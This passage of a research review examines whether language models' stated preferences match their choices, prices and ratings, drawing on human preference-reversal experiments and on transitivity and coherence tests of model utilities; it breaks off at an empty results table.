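When the stated questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time. Gemma 3 4B mostly answered "equal", and Qwen3 8B mostly "depends". Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings, then calculated Spearman's rho between the stated and revealed rankings:

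| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Forced choice can produce a preference that the model would not otherwise express. If a model gives "privacy" a probability of 51% and "truthfulness" 49%, it answers "privacy" every time at temperature 0. This counts as a full win in the ranking, the same as if the probability were 99%. A small position bias or a slight change of wording could have produced the two-point gap.

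These arbitrary wins can change a ranking. Suppose a model compares truthfulness with 15 other values, prefers truthfulness in five comparisons and would call the other ten equal. If it has to choose and happens to pick truthfulness in three of those ten, truthfulness has a win rate of 8/15, or 53%. Suppose privacy wins seven of ten clear comparisons and all five that the model would call equal, for a win rate of 12/15, or 80%. Privacy ranks higher, but the order reverses if we leave out the comparisons the model would call equal, because truthfulness then wins 100% and privacy 70%.

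The higher correlation in the second row supports this explanation. If forced answers to the stated questions had reflected real preferences, removing them should not have made the remaining answers better at predicting what the models chose in dilemmas. However, the two versions may also have differed in wording. For the forced version, Mahajan and colleagues reproduced an earlier test, with questions such as which value is "more important to uphold". Their neutral version asked which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to the dilemmas. Using identical wording with and without the neutral options would show how much the wording contributed.

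Leaving out neutral answers can also distort a ranking, because different values are then scored against different opponents. In the example, truthfulness might score 100% because the five values it beat would lose to almost any other value.

The low correlations in the last row are harder to interpret. When a model answers "depends" to most dilemmas, few choices remain for ranking the 16 values, so the ranking would be noisy even if the model's preferences were stable. Mahajan and colleagues therefore describe the correlation as unreliable in this case. They excluded models that gave neutral answers more than 99% of the time, but a model that gave them 95% of the time would still have only about 150 of its 3,000 choices left.

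A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness when the question describes no situation. It is also a safe answer for a model whose training discourages taking sides, as Gu and colleagues suspect Claude's does. In that case, a forced choice could reveal a real tendency that the neutral answer hides. To distinguish a real tendency from an arbitrary choice, researchers could repeat the forced question in several wordings with the options in both orders. Only a real tendency should survive these changes.

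Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and telling the model to follow it strictly. This rarely helped and often lowered the correlation, including for all the Claude models. In the programming study, by contrast, having the model first rank languages for a project brought most of its code into line with that ranking. A programmer needs only one language for a project, while a dilemma can involve several values on each side, and a fixed order of 16 values gives little guidance on how to weigh them.

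### Context, length and framing

The two halves of each comparison differ in more than framing. A trading platform requires far more text than a list of languages. A dilemma adds people and consequences to a bare principle, and long arguments change both the length of the answer and how researchers score it. Any of these differences could cause a mismatch. Tests of generator–validator consistency have less of this problem because they ask the model to judge its own answer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* avoids much of it by comparing prices inferred from the model's choices with prices the model gives directly.

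The term "revealed preference" can also overstate what a model's response to a described situation shows. Wang and colleagues object that the car in Gu and colleagues' test was hypothetical, so GPT-4.1 faced no actual choice. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to begin the one they picked. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models tended to pick the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also strongly avoided questions that asked for a product or service recommendation. These choices affected what the model did next, but they were still discriminative. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models which task they would recommend to someone else.

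Two more requests about the trading platform could separate the causes in the programming study. One would ask the model to name a single language, and the other would ask it to choose between C++ and Python. Both would call for a one-word answer about the same project, so they would differ mainly in framing. If GPT-4o-mini answered C++ both times and then wrote the program in Python, neither framing nor recall would explain the mismatch, which would have to come from writing code. If it named Python in the first request but chose C++ in the second, its answers would differ between framings even without a program to write.

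## Experiments that compare choosing with pricing and rating

Choosing between two options and pricing each one are both discriminative tasks, because the prompt supplies the options. If a model chooses one option but prices the other higher, the reason can't be that it failed to recall an option. The form of the answer alone can reverse a preference, as psychologists found in people decades ago.

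### Reversals in people

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with about the same expected value, the average result over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

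The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier one.

Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices were consistent with it.

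Lichtenstein and Slovic then asked other students for the highest price they would pay to play each bet, and in a third experiment had 14 students play for real money. They later took the experiment to a casino in Las Vegas, which they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). There, 44 players bet their own money. After a player named a selling price, a roulette wheel determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise the player had to play it. Naming a false price could therefore only hurt the player. The reversals persisted in all four experiments:

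| Participants | Price requested | Money | Chose safer bet, priced riskier bet higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students | Selling | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| 44 casino players | Selling | Real | 38.2% | 5.2% |

Careless answers would also produce contradictions, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether mistakes alone could explain the students' results. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with the same probability p in both tasks, but sometimes gives the wrong answer in either. To fit the results of the first experiment, p × (1 - p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. It comes closest when p is 0.5, but then the two kinds of contradiction should be equally common, and one was about 14 times as common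 as the other.

The casino experiment also tested whether players asked high prices because they liked gambling and wanted to keep the riskier bets. Players faced losing versions of the same bets and said how much they would pay to avoid playing them. If they liked gambling, they should have offered less to avoid the riskier bet. But when players had chosen the riskier of two losing bets, they offered more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet 76% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the answers about losing bets, mostly because players treated one bet in the pair as worth having and the other as worth avoiding.

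After the experiment with real money, the researchers interviewed 11 of the students and pointed out that their choices contradicted their prices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after hearing how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the riskier bet at their own high price, let them swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buy the safer bet back at their own low price, and start again. The other two defended their answers and did not change them.

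### Why a price draws attention to the payoff

The main explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A bet's price and payoff are both in dollars, but its chance of winning is not. The payoff should therefore count for more in pricing a bet than in choosing between bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found this pattern across the 49 pairs of bets in their buying experiment. More students priced the riskier bet higher when its winnings were larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the winnings had no relation to their choices (-0.03). The potential losses strongly predicted which bet students chose but did not predict which one they priced higher.

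A likely mechanism is that people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. In the example, the safer bet's expected value is only five cents below its $4 prize, while the riskier bet's is about $12 below its prize. In the first experiment, students asked an average of $3.56 more than the expected value for riskier bets and 7 cents less for safer ones. Tversky and colleagues later concluded that this overpricing of bets with low odds and high payoffs was the main cause of preference reversals, and that violations of transitivity could not adequately explain them.

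Scale compatibility also affects judgments that don't involve gambling. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, gave 77 students the previous year's market value of 12 companies, in dollars, and each company's current rank by profit. Half predicted the companies' current market values in dollars, and half predicted their ranks by market value. When one company had the higher past market value and another had the better profit rank, students predicting dollars favoured the one with the higher past value 72% of the time, and those predicting ranks did so 39% of the time.

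Starting from a number and adjusting it can't fully explain the effect. In a related experiment about course grades, students only had to say which of two people would do better, so they had no number to adjust. The group predicting who would get the higher grade picked the person with the better earlier grade 56% of the time, and the group predicting who would get the higher class rank did so 49% of the time, so the effect remained but was much smaller.

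Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) offer a different account of how people price bets and rate their attractiveness. They suggest that people value chances and payoffs the same way in both tasks but combine them differently, roughly multiplying them for a price and adding them for a rating. For example, multiplying gives $3.60 for a 90% chance of $4 and $4.20 for a 30% chance of $14, so the riskier bet gets the higher price. If a $20 payoff counts as much as a 100% chance of winning, adding gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for the safer bet and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 for the riskier one, so the safer bet gets the higher rating.

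People price and rate bets one at a time, so the difference between their prices and ratings shows that judging an option on its own does not cause the reversal. In earlier work, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that ratings, like choices, depended mainly on the chances of winning. A model's prices may therefore be a poor guide to the scores it would give the same options out of ten.

Preference reversals also occur when the options don't involve probabilities. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in consumer goods with improvements in air quality. People favored air quality more, relative to the consumer goods, when they chose between the two improvements than when they said how much they would pay for each.

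### Choosing and pricing bets with four models

In 2026, a researcher repeated the comparison of choices and prices with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The researcher preregistered the experiment, described the results in a forum post without peer review, and asked readers to criticize the method.

Each model saw 28 pairs of bets like those in the original experiments and eight control pairs in which one bet was clearly better. For each pair, it chose between the bets in one prompt and gave a selling price for each bet in two others, with no memory of its earlier answers. The researcher used three versions of the prompts, ran each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and collected ten answers to every question, for a total of 25,920 calls.

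For each pair, let p be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and q the share of price comparisons that put it higher, with ties split evenly. If we match choices with prices at random, they contradict each other at the rate

inconsistency = p(1 - q) + (1 - p)q

The first term covers the usual human reversal, choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers the opposite reversal. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices that bet higher only 35% of the time, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

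This rate includes random variation. A model that is evenly split in both tasks has an inconsistency of 0.5, even though p and q are the same. The researcher therefore also calculated |p - q|, the lowest rate that any matching of choices with price comparisons could produce. In the example, suppose the safer bet wins 80 of 100 choices and 35 of 100 price comparisons. Even if we match all 35 of those comparisons with choices of the safer bet, the other 45 choices of the safer bet are matched with prices that favour the riskier one, so the lower bound is 0.45. If both answers were random draws from the same preference, p and q would be equal and the bound would be zero.

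These are the averages for the main version of the prompts:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer bet, priced riskier bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier bet, priced safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Ten answers per question give only rough estimates of p and q, so the estimated bound will usually be above zero even if the true values are equal. If a model were evenly split on every pair, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 16 to 18 percentage points. Both bounds in the table are well above that, so this sampling noise can't account for them.

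However, a positive bound doesn't prove that a model's favourite changed, because one task may be noisier than the other. If p is 0.82 and q is 0.53, the two kinds of contradiction occur 39% and 10% of the time, almost exactly as in the first column, but the safer bet is the favourite in both tasks, though only narrowly in pricing. Values of 0.47 and 0.18 give the same two rates with the riskier bet as the favourite in both tasks. With 0.65 and 0.35, the rates are 42% and 12%, and the favourite does change. The averages fit any of these patterns or a mixture of them. The values of p and q for individual pairs would distinguish them.

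The control pairs make it unlikely that the models were just bad at pricing. Inconsistency was low when one bet was clearly better, and arose mainly when a better chance of winning came with a smaller payoff. The researcher also balanced the order of the bets, and the models never refused outright, so position bias and missing answers are unlikely causes.

More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. But the remaining contradictions were no less one-sided, with the usual human reversal making up 80% of contradictions at the lowest reasoning settings and 83% at the highest, compared with 93% in the first experiment with students. The models also wrote about ten times as much on average at the highest settings, so longer answers may have contributed to the improvement, although Gemini improved without writing more.

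Scale compatibility could explain the direction of the reversals, since models learn from text by people who presumably price things this way. Alternatively, the models may have been trained on descriptions of preference reversals and reproduce the textbook pattern when given a familiar pair of bets. The researcher suggests testing this with less familiar gambles.

### Fitting one dollar value to each item

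Models can give conflicting answers even when two questions both call for a dollar amount. The Cornell-led study *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, from August 2026, gave models a short description of a user, such as a traveller whose main priority is a low fare. In one question, the models had to state the most the user would pay for an item. In another, they saw two offers with listed prices and had to state how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between them. A negative answer meant the second offer had to become cheaper.

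If U is the value of an item to the user, the two answers should satisfy

adjustment = (U of item B - price of B) - (U of item A - price of A)

Suppose a model says the user would pay at most $300 for flight A and $380 for flight B, and the listed prices are $250 and $300. Flight A leaves the user $50 better off and flight B $80, so B's price could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent. If the model is asked for this increase and answers -$10, its answer implies that the user prefers A, although its valuations favour B. An answer of +$10 would also be inconsistent with the valuations, but it would still favour B.

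The researchers measured a model's overall inconsistency by finding the item values that best fit all of its answers. In the example, the best-fitting values for the flights are $313 and $367. Each of the model's three answers differs from this fit by about $13, even though the adjustment was $40 away from what the two valuations implied, because the fit spreads a contradiction over several answers.

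The study tested six models on 16 pairs of offers, each under three user descriptions. It collected 15 answers to every question, at the default temperature or a temperature of 1. The table gives the typical error after fitting, as a percentage of the average listed price. The last two columns compare the adjustments with the valuations across 48 cases. They count the differences too large to be sampling noise and the cases in which the two methods clearly favoured different offers.

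| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Clear difference | Clear reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
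| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Qwen had the fewest clear differences but the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from run to run, which makes differences harder to distinguish from noise. A low count in the last two columns is therefore weak evidence of consistency.

The hotel errors can't be compared fairly with the others, which are much smaller. The hotel test had only three items, rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, so three values had to fit the answers to 23 questions. In the flight test, 19 values had to fit 38 answers, and having more values to adjust makes it easier to fit inconsistent answers. The hotel prices were also much further apart, at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night.

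Large errors did not mean frequent reversals. Across the six models, 12 of the 19 clear reversals involved flights and only one involved hotels. A likely reason is that many hotel offers were so unequal that even a $100 error did not change their order, while a small error could reverse the order of two similar flights. The number of reversals is more useful to a developer who only needs to know which offer to recommend, while the errors in dollars are more useful to one who uses the amounts to negotiate a price.

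Answers to a single type of question were inconsistent too. If B is worth $20 more than A to the user, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. The direct answer clearly differed from the sum of the two steps in 66 of 96 cases for Claude Opus 4.8 and in 6 for Qwen. Only seven cases across all the models were clear reversals. In a smaller test, the researchers split four changes, such as making a flight longer, into finer steps. Going from two steps to 16 raised the average error from 5.8% of the price to 11.6% for GPT-5.5, and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS. Rounding could produce errors like these. If a model rounds an adjustment of $6 up to $10 at every step, 16 steps add up to $160 instead of $96.

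The test assumes quasi-linearity, which means that value and money add, so an extra dollar matters equally however much the user has already spent. A budget can violate this assumption even when the user's preferences are consistent. Suppose a traveller has $400 and would pay all of it for either of two hotels if it were the only one available, though one is better. If the hotels are listed at $100 and $150, her equal maximum prices imply that the better one must become $50 cheaper to be as attractive as the other. But she might gladly pay $80 more for the better hotel, because neither price is near her limit.

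This objection is partly convincing here because several user descriptions mentioned limits. One referred to "a reasonable rental budget", and another said that the user would not pay for a better hotel "without limit". The objection is weaker for flights, where reversals were most common even though none of the three descriptions set a firm limit. The researchers also point out that people may be just as inconsistent when they answer these questions, and that the study had no human participants to compare with the models.

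Scale compatibility does not easily explain the disagreement, because the answers to both questions are in dollars. However, the question about two offers shows their listed prices, while the question about a single item shows none. The models might be adjusting their answers from those prices, much as people adjust from the payoff of a bet.

### Prices inferred from choices

A researcher can also infer a price from a language model's choices instead of asking for one. If the model chooses a room with a better view when it costs $50 more, but not when it costs $60 more, its willingness to pay for the view is between $50 and $60. A logit model like the one in *PriceBench* can estimate this amount from many choices between rooms.

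Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method with 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. They told each model that it was choosing for a user who relied on its decisions. The rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The table compares the models' implied values with estimates from an earlier study of how people chose between such rooms:

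| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did and valued the club and refunds more. Differences between the models are less certain. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms in every pair, Llama's value for the view fell from 511 to 193 and GPT-4o's rose from 116 to 365, reversing their order. Gemini's fell only from 264 to 241. Gemini's values also varied the least when the researchers paraphrased the prompt.

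Longer descriptions greatly raised the models' estimates of what a feature was worth, but they also changed what the user would get. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from rooms with club access cut the estimated value of the club by almost half in all three models. Adding details about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this effect. But a club with breakfast is worth more than one that might not serve any, and a person would probably pay more for it too. Repeating the same facts at greater length would better test whether wording alone can raise the estimates.

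Estimates can also become meaningless when price hardly affects the choice. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The calculation divides by the weight on price, so a weight close to zero makes the result enormous. The value of a refundable booking rose by a factor of 26 and that of the smartphone by a factor of 131. A change in the price weight alone would have multiplied every value by the same factor, so the traveller's description also changed how the model weighed the features against each other.

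Reusens and colleagues had to leave out four smaller models because their choices often followed the order of the options instead of the features of the rooms, or implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. Such a model can still give a plausible price when asked what a harbour view is worth, so a plausible answer doesn't guarantee that the model's choices reflect that price.

It is still unclear whether stated and inferred prices agree for the larger models. Reusens and colleagues collected choices but did not ask for prices. The Cornell-led study asked for prices and adjustments, and inferred the preferred offer without asking the model to choose. Only the experiment with bets collected both choices and prices for the same options.

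### Free-form and structured answers

A model's choice can also change with the format of its reply. Another forum post, also not peer-reviewed, describes an experiment in which GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of two tasks they would rather do. The 12 options included writing a short poem, designing a deep-sea creature, planning to sabotage nuclear power plants and doing nothing. In the free-form version, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 Nano identified its choice. In the structured version, the model had to return one of the two options in a fixed data format.

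The author fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of choices and rated each task by the logarithm of its strength, with doing nothing set at 0. A task rated 0.4 would beat doing nothing about 60% of the time, and one rated 2.2 would beat it 90% of the time. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and both models, so the formats agreed on which tasks were better than doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings differed, in some cases by more than their margins of error.

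Refusals explain part of the difference. In the free-form version, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, so there was little evidence for ranking those tasks and their ratings were uncertain. The structured version produced an answer every time, but some answers may be arbitrary, as in Mahajan and colleagues' forced choices between values. The free-form version also let the models reason before choosing. An intermediate version, with room to reason and a fixed list of answers that included "neither", would help separate the effect of refusals from the effect of reasoning.

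As with the weights in *PriceBench*, larger ratings can simply reflect more consistent choices. Comparing the order of the tasks in the two formats would be more informative than comparing each task's ratings.

The author also tested whether ratings are additive by having both models choose between sequences of two tasks, using only structured answers. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its tasks' separate ratings, but the match was imperfect, especially for Haiku 4.5, which rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person can enjoy writing a poem without wanting another assignment right afterwards.

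## Statistical tests for a single underlying ranking

A model's pairwise choices can conflict even when the question and answer format stay the same. Some conflict is inevitable when answers vary from run to run. Researchers have therefore tested whether a single ranking plus random noise can account for all of the model's choices.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 50% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the higher of the other two rates. A rate of 60% would pass only the weak test.

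The strong form follows if a model has one fixed score for each option, adds random noise of the same kind to every score, and picks the option with the higher total. This is a simple random utility model. One example, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts exactly how often A should beat C. If A beats B by odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C by 7 to 3, A should beat C by 28 to 3, or about 90% of the time.

A model might instead switch between several rankings, each of them transitive. With three options, a mixture of rankings can produce the observed rates only if

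0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) - P(A over C) ≤ 1

These invented rates show how the three conditions differ:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak form | Strong form | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% | Passes | Passes | Possible |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | Passes | Fails | Possible |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Possible |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Passes | Fails | Impossible |

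In the last row, every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, so A would always beat C.

### An early test and the effect of position

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models compare the answer options of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions, two at a time, at temperature 0. When the two options swapped places, the share of pairs for which a model chose the same option ranged from 67% (GPT-4o) to 83% (Qwen 1.5 110B). The models' transitivity scores ranged from 89 to 97, compared with 59 for random choices.

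Zhao and colleagues describe this transitivity as poor, although it is far above chance. The scores may also be too high, because the researchers calculated them separately for each presentation order. If the prompts list A before B, B before C and A before C, a model that always picks the first option will make perfectly transitive choices that reflect only position bias.

Zhao and colleagues also asked for complete rankings, once from best to worst and once from worst to best. The two rankings matched fully in only 28% to 45% of cases. But exam questions are a doubtful test of preference, as the researchers acknowledge. Once a model has identified the correct answer, it may have no reason to rank the three wrong ones in any particular order.

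### One utility for each of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for coherence. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and averaged the answers over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" counted as evenly split between the two outcomes.

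They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x - μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%. This is a Thurstonian model. To use their comparisons efficiently, Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on outcomes with similar estimated means and few comparisons so far.

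The fitted utilities predicted which outcome a model would favour in other pairs, more accurately for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The accuracy figures mainly support the weak form of transitivity, because they record only which outcome won more often. A pair that splits 60–40 counts the same as one that splits 90–10. The Thurstonian model doesn't require the strong form either, because each outcome has its own σ. Suppose A, B and C have means of 5.4, 4.2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 8. A then beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. The ranking by means is still A, B, C, and it always predicts the more frequent choice.

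Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across seven languages, with altered punctuation and typing errors, with different option labels and wordings, and after long extracts of unrelated code. The utilities correlated strongly between versions, so those surface features can't explain the ranking in these two models. However, a correlation across such varied outcomes can stay high even when similar outcomes change places, because translation is unlikely to reorder very different ones.

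They also argue that a model that always answers "A", whichever option is listed first, is expressing indifference, because averaging its answers over the two orders made its other choices easier to predict. But averaging would also help if a position bias overrode a slight preference, so the improvement doesn't establish indifference.

### Several rankings instead of one

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the strong form directly. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the more populous American city and the isotope with the longer half-life. The prompts used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders and labelled the options with randomly chosen letters.

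For every three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the strong requirement. With rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, the shortfall is 20 points. Random variation produces some shortfall even when a model has one ranking, so they estimated how much to expect:

1. They calculated each item's average win rate against all the others.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts the result of a pair from the difference between the two average win rates. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell.
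3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, with as many comparisons of each pair as in the real data.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a clear cycle in the self-driving car task. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

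Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained. Its median size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car task. Both are statistically significant, but only the larger would matter much to someone using the choices.

Position bias remains when the presentation order is held fixed, and it can make a model with a single underlying ranking fail the test. Suppose a model slightly prefers A to B and B to C but also favours whichever item comes first, and the prompts list the items in the order C, A, B. It might then choose C over A 62% of the time, A over B 77% and C over B 67%. The last figure is 10 points below the 77% needed to meet the strong requirement. Averaging both orders would give 54% for A over B, 56% for B over C and 60% for A over C, which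 passes. The main analysis combined the two orders, but it also combined the wordings, which could each produce a different ranking. A cleaner test would average the orders within a single wording.

The simulated choices also only approximate a single ranking. Average win rates bunch together near the top and bottom of a ranking, so the same difference in win rate can mean a stronger preference there than in the middle. One could measure how often the procedure wrongly rejects a single ranking by running it on choices generated by a Bradley–Terry model. An excess of 9 points is less likely to come from this approximation than an excess of 0.02.

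The paper's alternative explanation is that a model draws on several rankings. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two times out of three, although none of the three rankings contains a cycle. Chawla and colleagues represent this with a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

P(i over j) = sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 - α(k)) × s(i,k) / (s(i,k) + s(j,k))]

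Here π(k) is how often the model uses ranking k, s(i,k) is the strength of item i in that ranking, and α(k) is the share of its answers that are coin flips.

To test the mixture, the paper divided the item pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the car task, and small or absent for jokes and cities, so part of the paper's evidence for several rankings depends on the task.

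The number of rankings also tracks the mixture's improvement over a single ranking less closely than Chawla and colleagues suggest. They summarise the fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 for city populations, though the mixture predicted little better than one ranking on that task. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking. One of these was OLMo's comparison of half-lives, where its excess shortfall was 7.7 points, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain that shortfall.

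Several rankings also do not necessarily represent several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the most common one. Population is a matter of fact, so this looks like unstable knowledge. The car task gives the pluralist interpretation more support, because human answers also split into recognisable patterns. About 59% of the human answers fitted a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% fitted one that protected law-abiding people of high status. But the human answers came from many people, while each model's answers came from one system.

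### Making an option gradually better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and added better and worse versions of each. The researchers varied the quality or intensity of one property and avoided changing the number of items, so a poor generator could become an excellent one but not five generators. They checked the order of the versions with GPT-5.5 and kept 100 seven-step sequences.

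Each model compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times at temperature 0, half in each order. As an outcome improves, it should never win less often against the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-step curves met this requirement. Rates ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had not been trained as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

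The requirement follows from strong transitivity. If a model prefers the excellent generator to the poor one, it should choose the excellent one over any third option at least as often as it chooses the poor one over that option. When the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average, so they usually recognised the improvement.

A language model can fail the test without having preferences that form a cycle. If the win rate falls from 80% to 75% when an outcome improves, the strong form fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the fixed statement. One such dip anywhere in the seven steps is enough for the whole curve to fail. Even so, a statistical model that used the steps predicted unseen choices with an average AUC of 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the steps. AUC is the probability that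 the statistical model gives a higher predicted value to a case in which the language model chose the outcome than to one in which it didn't, so 50% is chance.

A model can also pass if its preferences don't respond to the improvements, because a flat curve never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate although only 58% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend. The base version of GLM-4.5 had such a trend in 87% of its curves but failed on most of them because of small reversals. The pass rate therefore reflects both coherence and decisiveness.

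In these results, the larger model wasn't always the more coherent one. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised these rates to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered the rate for the assistant version of GLM-4.5 from 80% to 71%. Results from three GPT-5.4 models aren't enough to refute a trend across the 23 models in *Utility Engineering*, particularly since the two studies measured coherence differently.

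### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the morally worse of two short descriptions. Each described a violation of one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. They used six sets of descriptions of decreasing severity and showed each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

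Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token. They tested whether the 21 probabilities in each set fitted one ranking in the weak sense, fitted one ranking with every choice at 90% or more, or fitted any mixture of rankings:

| Model | One ranking at 90% or more | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
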